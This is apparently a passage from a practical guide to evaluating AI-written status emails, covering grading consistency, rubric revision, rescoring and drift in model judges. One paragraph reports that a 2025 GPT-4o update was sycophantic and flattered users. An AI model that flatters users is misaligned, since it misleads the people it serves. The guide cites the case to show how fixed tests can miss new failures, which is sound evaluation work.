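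The sorting also depended on the researchers' interpretation. They called a reversal a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible reason to prefer one score to another, so all 18 reversals on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges unsurprisingly went into that category. But someone might give a greeting 50 to mean "nothing special" and 100 to mean "nothing wrong". They would be using the scale in a confusing way, but they would still have an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently.

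They also tested whether wording affected ratings of how harmful a request was. When two requests meant the same thing, 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, but there were only three such pairs. In the same dataset, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. The paper treats this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Part of the link could come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything at 100 will look consistent even if they haven't read carefully.

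For Marta, the categories are more useful than the counts. If she can only choose between good and bad, she will give a grade even when she has no view. A third option, "don't mind", lets her record that she has none. She can also ask whether she would spend half a minute changing the email before sending it. If not, the difference probably shouldn't decide which model she uses.

### Why some grades repeat better

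Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found higher consistency on a different task. Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of replies on a five-point scale, and each person rated three of the pairs twice. Across the 24 repeats, they gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. No rating changed by more than one point.

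The 16 out of 24 (67%) is close to the 68% in the three-day test, but the tasks differed. Giving exactly the same rating out of five is harder than preferring the same side again. The rating task was easier in other ways. People judged how alike the replies were, not which they would rather receive, and the instructions defined all five ratings. The repeats came in the same round, at least 12 items later and with the two replies swapped, so people had less time to forget their answers or change their minds.

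Labels can stay consistent over a long gap when rules settle the answer. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one person labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and met the same phrases again weeks or months later, with no record of the earlier decisions. The two sets of labels agreed more than 99% of the time. The paper calls this an upper bound, because repeated stock phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

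Noise can also differ between criteria within one task. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts marked errors in descriptions of video clips and later marked a sample again. In Italian, agreement between the two rounds (κ) was 0.66 for awkward English-style wording but only 0.19 for missing names. The second time, they marked only a third of the missing names they had marked the first time. These figures rest on a few dozen marks each, but an omission may be easier to overlook than an odd phrase. Marta should count reversals separately for each criterion, because "leaves out the lost records" may be hard to grade reliably even if it sounds more objective than "sounds like me".

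### Regrading ten status emails

Marta can check her own grades in an evening:

1. She waits until she has mostly forgotten the emails. Two weeks is a reasonable guess.
2. She draws ten graded emails at random. Choosing the ones she doubts would exaggerate her inconsistency.
3. She hides the old grades and the models' names, and shuffles the emails.
4. She grades all ten and writes a reason for each, including the ones she passes.
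5. Only then does she look at the old grades and sort the reversals into those with a named new criterion and those without a stated reason.

Hiding the old grades matters because people's ratings move towards a number they can see. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) found that showing raters a number also made their ratings more consistent in general. If Marta could see her old grades, she would look more reliable, but only because she was copying them.

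The new order helps Marta notice when the previous emails affected a grade. A mediocre email may look good to her after three terrible ones. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one person regrading texts reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of very subjective texts. This is one person's impression, though the paper cites similar effects in ratings of product reviews and offensive language.

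She writes her reasons before she sees the old grades because otherwise she would be explaining reversals she already knew about. Suppose these are her results:

| Email | First grade | Second grade | Reason for the second grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Good | Clear and the right length |
| 2 | Good | Bad | Offers to "jump on a call" |
| 3 | Bad | Bad | Leaves out the lost records |
| 4 | Good | Good | Launch date comes first |
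| 5 | Bad | Good | Seems fine |
| 6 | Good | Bad | Not quite right |
| 7 | Good | Good | Short and accurate |
| 8 | Good | Bad | Offers a call nobody asked for |
| 9 | Bad | Bad | Padded |
| 10 | Good | Good | Nothing to change |

Four grades changed. Marta gave the same new reason for her grades on emails 2 and 8, so these changes may be examples of the drift that Shankar and colleagues described. She drafts a criterion against unnecessary offers of a call and searches the other eight emails for them. She finds one in email 7, which she passed both times. Either she overlooked it, or the offer wasn't what bothered her in emails 2 and 8.

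The reasons for emails 5 and 6 contain nothing she could put in a rubric. She first checks which emails came just before them in each round, then grades both a third time in a different order. If she has a settled view and errs 20% of the time, the majority of three independent grades will be wrong only about 10% of the time. If she has no settled view, the third grade will be as random as the first two. She can't tell from one reversal whether she has a settled view, but if her grade keeps changing and she can't say why, she should mark the email "don't mind".

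Ten emails are enough to find a missing criterion but too few to measure how often her grades are inconsistent. Of the eight grades left after setting aside emails 2 and 8, two changed without a stated reason. That is 25%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 7% to 59%.

Marta can also check her consistency without waiting. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes testing whether a person's comparisons are consistent with each other, because repeating the same items introduces biases. If Marta prefers email A to B and B to C, she should prefer A to C. She would need to test many sets of three emails, since random choices give a consistent order three times out of four.

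### Testing a stated reason

A specific reason for a changed grade is better evidence of drift than no reason, but people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and they talked about differences between the stockings.

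Wu tested something similar with replies from language models. Fifty people each chose the better of two replies in 20 comparisons. In four of these, Wu then showed them the reply they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They did not report 91% of the 200 swaps. One person compared replies to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one about Lucifer's association with the planet Venus. After the swap, this person praised the other reply for its "specific and accurate information", although it contained factual errors.

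The 91% probably overstates how easily Marta would be fooled. People saw only one reply when they gave their reasons, and some may have noticed the swap without mentioning it. Forty percent showed some awareness of the swaps, and some justifications matched the reply the person had originally chosen. The participants also had no personal stake in the replies. Still, the experiment shows that a fluent, detailed reason can be made up afterwards.

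A real reason should predict Marta's grades on emails she hasn't seen. She can have a model write five new status emails, each in two versions that differ only in whether they offer a call. She should also include pairs that differ in length or greeting, so that the offer is less obvious as the thing being tested. She then grades all the emails one at a time in random order. If she fails only the version with the offer in all five pairs that differ in the offer, chance is unlikely to explain the result, and the criterion belongs in her rubric. If she usually gives both versions the same grade, she should look for something else that emails 2 and 8 have in common, such as their length.

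## What changing criteria mean for a fixed test

Suppose the paired emails confirm that Marta dislikes offers to "jump on a call", and she adds a criterion against them. Her rubric now fits her wishes better, but her September scores aren't comparable with those from March, when an email with such an offer could pass. If she leaves the criterion out, the scores stay comparable, but her suite will keep passing emails that she would edit before sending.

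School testing has had this problem for decades. The US government regularly tests samples of students in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) to see whether they are learning more than earlier students did. *Measuring Change in a Changing World* (Ho, 2022) describes the dilemma for the board that oversees these tests. Measuring change requires holding the test constant, but what students learn keeps changing, so a constant test slowly stops measuring what schools teach.

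Even small changes to a test can distort its results. NAEP's results seemed to show a steep drop in reading between 1984 and 1986, and Zwick (1992) attributes part of it to changes in the order and context of the questions. Education Week (1990) quotes an official analysis: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Adding a criterion could likewise alter the judge's verdicts on Marta's old criteria, unless the judge gets each criterion in a separate call.

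### Two models under two rubrics

NAEP can't go back and give a new test to the students of 1984. Marta can apply September's rubric to emails from March, as long as she has kept them. Suppose her suite has grown to 50 tasks, and she wants to know whether a new model is better than her old one. She scores both models' emails under both rubrics:

| | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
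| Old rubric | 40 | 43 | 3 |
| New rubric | 33 | 41 | 8 |
| Effect of the revision | −7 | −2 | |

If she had kept only the old total, she would compare 40 with 41 and think the models were about equally good. That difference of one mixes the change of model with the change of rubric:

41 − 40 = (41 − 33) + (33 − 40) = 8 − 7

She can also split it by way of the old rubric:

41 − 40 = (43 − 40) + (41 − 43) = 3 − 2

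Both sums are correct, so there is no single figure for how much better the new model is. It gains eight tasks by her current standard, which is the one that matters when she chooses a model. The gain is three tasks by her March standard, and a difference that small could easily be luck.

The totals don't show what the revision did to individual emails. Suppose nine of the old model's emails and four of the new model's used to pass but now fail because of the criterion about calls. Marta has also raised the word limit from 150 to 200 for weeks with a serious problem, so two emails from each model that used to fail now pass. The old model's score is then 40 − 9 + 2 = 33, and the new model's is 43 − 4 + 2 = 41. To see these changes, she needs to keep each email's verdict on every criterion.

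The revision may also have favoured the new model unfairly, if Marta noticed the offers of a call while reading mostly the old model's emails.

Ho would call Marta's table a "gold" bridge study, which uses both versions of a test at both times. A "silver" study uses both versions only at the later time. The *2004 Bridge Study* by NCES, the US education statistics agency, was a silver study. NCES randomly gave students either the original test or a revised one. It traced the differences in results to students with disabilities and English learners, whom the revised test could include because it offered them accommodations. It could then continue the old trend line. Marta's stored emails let her run a gold study whenever she wants, but only for changes to criteria. If she adds a new task, the old model has to attempt it too, and its maker may have withdrawn the model by then.

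### Rescoring can go wrong

Rescoring an old output produces a new measurement, with its own errors. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, rescored stored results from τ²-bench, which tests AI agents on simulated customer service. One update had changed the criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks. Applying the new criteria to 800 old conversations reversed 77 verdicts, some in each direction, and swapped the order of two models. The update's release notes listed the changed tasks but included no warning that scores were no longer comparable.

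A fault in the same software did more damage. The software misidentified the type of four files from simulated phone-company support and rebuilt the conversations without the customer's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points, but the software still printed them as ordinary results. A similar file that it identified correctly scored the same as before, which helped Liu find the cause.

Marta can use the same check. Before she applies the new rubric, she scores March's emails again with March's rubric. If the old model gets 36 instead of 40, something other than the rubric has changed, perhaps her code or her judge, and she has to find out what before she switches rubrics.

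### What can stay frozen

Stored outputs should never change. Marta should keep each one with its prompt, notes, model name and date. Tasks can also stay the same for a long time, but they eventually go out of date, and it's better to retire one than to edit it. When the database project ends, for example, she will learn little about her next job from its status emails. Ho compares this to the consumer price index, which replaces rotary phones with mobile phones when people stop buying the old kind.

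Factual checks rarely need revision, because an email that gives the wrong launch date will be as bad next year as it is now. Marta may still have to fix the code, for instance if it rejects "March 21st". A fix doesn't change her standard, but it can change scores, so she should rerun the fixed check on every stored email.

Criteria for taste and tone need regular review, and so do thresholds. A 150-word limit is a preference, even though code can check it. It could change if the director starts reading the emails on a laptop or asks for more detail after a bad week.

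When Marta revises the rubric, she should edit the existing text rather than have a model write a new one. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) compared three rubrics that the same model had written independently for each programming task. The rubrics separated good submissions from bad ones about equally well and divided the weight between broad topics almost identically. But a submission's score varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated judgments under one rubric (standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.020). If Marta generated a new rubric every quarter, her scores would change even if her wishes and the models stayed the same.

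### New models fail in new ways

A new model might avoid every fault listed in Marta's criteria but end every email by congratulating the director on a great week. No criterion covers this, so the emails pass.

In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was too eager to please its users. The company reported that its tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good and that a small trial suggested users liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

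A high score on old criteria therefore shows that a model avoids familiar faults, and Marta may still dislike its emails. She can estimate how often by reading some of the emails that passed:

share she would send = share that pass × share of the passing emails that she would send

Suppose she reads ten passing emails from each model and would send nine of the old model's and seven of the new model's. Under the new rubric, the estimated share of all emails she would send is 0.66 × 0.9 = 59% for the old model and 0.82 × 0.7 = 57% for the new one, so the new model's lead disappears. Ten emails give only a rough estimate, and the formula assumes she wouldn't send any email that fails. Still, the four passing emails she rejected are the best place to look for a missing criterion.

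### When the judge changes

A change in the model judge can also shift scores, even when Marta's standard and the emails stay the same. This is called judge drift, and it can happen when she switches to a newer judge or when a company updates a model without changing its name.

A newer judge isn't reliably better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared neighbouring sizes of Qwen3 and neighbouring releases of MiniMax, two Chinese model families, on four sets of human judgments. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a clear improvement, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. Asking one judge several times and taking the majority verdict hardly helped, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. On one dataset, five votes raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46% to 48%.

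Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, examined what changes when a new version of a judge replaces an old one. They had pairs of judges score the same research proposals with the same rubric, and ran the judges twice to measure ordinary variation. The table gives the average shift in scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. The last column shows how much more the top 30% of proposals changed between the paired judges than between two runs of the same judge.

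| Old and new judge | Average shift | Extra change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | 0.11 stricter (possibly zero) | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 14 points |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 0.73 stricter | 9 points |

New versions were sometimes stricter and sometimes more lenient, so Marta can't apply a standard correction. She could also miss the worst problem by looking only at the average. Gemma's average barely changed, but its new version was much stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, so it reordered the list more than any other new version.

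Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of failure. If a judge has only become stricter or more lenient, its users can adjust the scores. If it ranks outputs differently, they have to rescore everything or keep the old judge. If it no longer distinguishes good from bad, they shouldn't use it. The new Mistral judge failed in this last way, giving 93% of proposals the same score. Its written reasons were still specific to each proposal, so a user who read only those might not have noticed the problem. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of scores, so a prompt that suits one version may not suit the next.

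To identify the kind of failure, they have both judges score a fixed set of outputs, called reference items. They used 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. When the new judge worked properly, about 24 items were usually enough to reach the same diagnosis as the full set, if they included both good and bad examples. The diagnostic thresholds came partly from the data they were meant to explain, but they also gave sensible diagnoses for two later pairs of judges. Reference items are better for spotting a problem than for measuring its size. With GPT-5.5, 12.5% of the reference items crossed the pass mark, compared with 33% of the wider set.

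Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, used reference items to answer a related question. When a product's scores fall, has the product become worse, or has the judge changed? The method starts with outputs that people have already scored, and the current judge keeps rescoring them. For each one, it calculates:

gap = judge's score − human score

A decline in the product can't affect these old outputs, so if the average gap moves, the judge must have changed. The rule attributes the change to the judge if the reference items trigger an alarm before the product's scores do, or within a set period afterwards. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the product.

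Li tested this on chatbot answers and summaries, with 60 simulated runs for each condition. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and raised most scores, by no more than 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 reference items and frequent rescoring, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 items and less frequent rescoring, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 4 of 60 on summaries.

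A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test of the method because it lowered the scores, just as a worse product would. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries (the paper gives 240, but its table contains 120). The product had also become worse in half of these runs, and the rule attributes the change to the judge whenever both have changed. So if Marta's reference emails show that her judge has drifted, the model she is testing may have become worse too.

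Scores from the old and new Gemini judges correlated least on verbosity and complexity. The correlation was 0.46 for verbosity, compared with 0.88 for helpfulness. This is another reason for Marta to count words with code.

About 30 reference emails would suit her, including some clearly good and some clearly bad ones. That is enough to reveal a large change in the judge but not a subtle one. Suppose a new judge reverses eight of the 30 verdicts, while rerunning the old judge reverses only two. If all eight change from pass to fail, the new judge is stricter. If four change from pass to fail and four from fail to pass, the pass rate stays the same, but the new judge is applying different criteria. In both cases she should use her own grades on the reference emails to choose one judge, then score both models' stored emails with it.

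Those grades can go out of date too, which Li calls "anchor staleness". If Marta decides that offers of a call are unacceptable, a judge that still passes them will seem to disagree with her even though it hasn't changed. She should regrade the reference emails after each revision and keep the old grades next to the new ones. She can detect judge drift without her grades by comparing the judge's old and new verdicts on the same emails under the same version of the rubric.

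She should also choose her test dates in advance. A common way to watch for drift is to repeat a significance test after every new result. In Li's simulations on chatbot answers, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Recording the judge's name and version helps, but it may not always be enough. Liu Zewen (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, found that a dated version of GPT-4o strongly influenced another model's choice of strategy in May 2026 but had no such influence in a repeat in June. The paper attributes the change to a silent update. But the effect came back on 27 June when the researcher used the same version through another service, so the first service may have caused the change. Marta should also record which service she uses to reach the judge.

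### Freeze, revise or keep a core

Freezing the whole suite is the simplest policy. It stops Marta from weakening a criterion when a model she likes fails it, and she never has to rescore anything after a revision. It works best over a few months, or for a question like "Is my usual model still as good as it was in March?" Over several years, the suite would end up testing what she used to want. It would also preserve her mistakes, such as a word limit that leaves no room to explain the lost records.

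Ho makes the best case for revising often. What students learn changes gradually, so their scores need to be comparable only within a "moving window" of four to eight years. Ho compares a fixed set of reference questions to an oak that eventually breaks, and a set that changes a little at a time to a bamboo that bends. Marta, too, mostly needs to compare this year's models with each other. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives another reason to revise often. It added criteria to rubrics while a model was training on them, and these covered qualities, such as evidence and practicality, that the original human-written criteria had often missed. In training, though, a model can learn to exploit its rubric, whereas the models Marta tests once a month never see hers.

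Frequent revision takes a lot of work when only Marta can judge a criterion. If she changes what "sounds like me" means, she has to reread 100 emails to compare two models on 50 tasks. She will also have more chances to mistake a careless grade for a new preference. Ho can accept some loss of exact meaning because NAEP reports averages for large groups, but in Marta's suite a single new criterion lowered one model's score by nine tasks out of 50.

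A compromise is to keep a stable core of criteria and revise the rest on recorded dates. NAEP does something similar with two series of tests. According to NCES, the long-term series has stayed relatively unchanged since 1990, while the main series changes about once a decade. The drawback is that the two series can give different results. The National Assessment Governing Board notes that their trends don't quite match over the same years.

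This policy suits Marta best, as long as she decides in advance what each score is for. She can use the current rubric to choose a model, and the core to check whether her usual model has become worse. The core will consist mostly of facts and firm prohibitions, so a decline in tone might not affect its score. She can check for that by comparing new emails with stored ones.

### Revising before the names are revealed

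The most serious objection to revising criteria is that it lets people excuse a model they already favour, and a stable core doesn't fully answer this. Suppose Marta enjoys talking to the new model, then finds that its emails fail her test because they contain filler. She might decide that a little filler makes an email warmer. She could sincerely believe this, even if she would never have thought of it had the other model written those emails.

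People change their criteria when they judge each other. *Constructed Criteria* describes three experiments in which people assessed men and women for stereotypically male or female jobs. Participants redefined what the job required to match whatever credentials the candidate of the preferred gender had, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

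Marta can likewise revise her rubric before she knows which model wrote which email. She has a script remove the names and shuffle the emails, reads equal numbers from each model, and writes down her changes with reasons. She then scores both models before revealing the names. She saves any later change for the next revision and judges it on new emails, with the names hidden again. Zhang and Yang followed a similar rule in their study, recording each of the 17 changes to their plan before they saw the results it could affect.

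This protects Marta less if she can recognise a model by its style, as regular users often can. She could ask a colleague to read the proposed changes without seeing any scores. She can also require every new criterion to pass two tests. The first comes from *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which has a model improve rubrics and accepts a new criterion only if an output could fail it while passing all the others. This keeps her from penalising the same fault twice. The second comes from *RubricArmor* (2026), which has a separate model compare the verdicts on one answer under the old and new criteria. That model must reject changes that would exclude valid answers, and it can't treat a changed verdict alone as proof that the revision was right. Marta can apply this test herself by reading the emails whose verdicts changed and asking whether she agrees with each change.

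### A revision record for the status emails

Marta's record needs only a few lines for each revision. The scores below are out of 50. She calculated them all on 11 September, with the same judge and the same stored emails.

| Version and date | Change | Reason | Names hidden? | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6 March | First full rubric | None needed | Not applicable | 40 | 43 |
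| 2a, 11 September | Fail any offer of a call that the notes don't mention | She gave this reason for two changed grades, and new pairs of emails confirmed it | Yes | 31 | 39 |
| 2b, 11 September | Allow 200 words in weeks with a serious problem | 150 words left no room to explain the lost records | Yes | 33 | 41 |
| Postponed, 11 September | Allow one sentence of encouragement | She thought of it after learning which model had won | No | Not scored | Not scored |

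Below the table she notes two more things:

- **Core criteria:** Dates and numbers match the notes, the email reports any serious problem, and it doesn't criticise a colleague. These haven't changed since March. The old model passes 45 tasks on them and the new model 46.
- **Judge:** The version is the same as in March. Rescoring the 30 reference emails with the March rubric reversed one verdict, and so did running the judge again straight afterwards.
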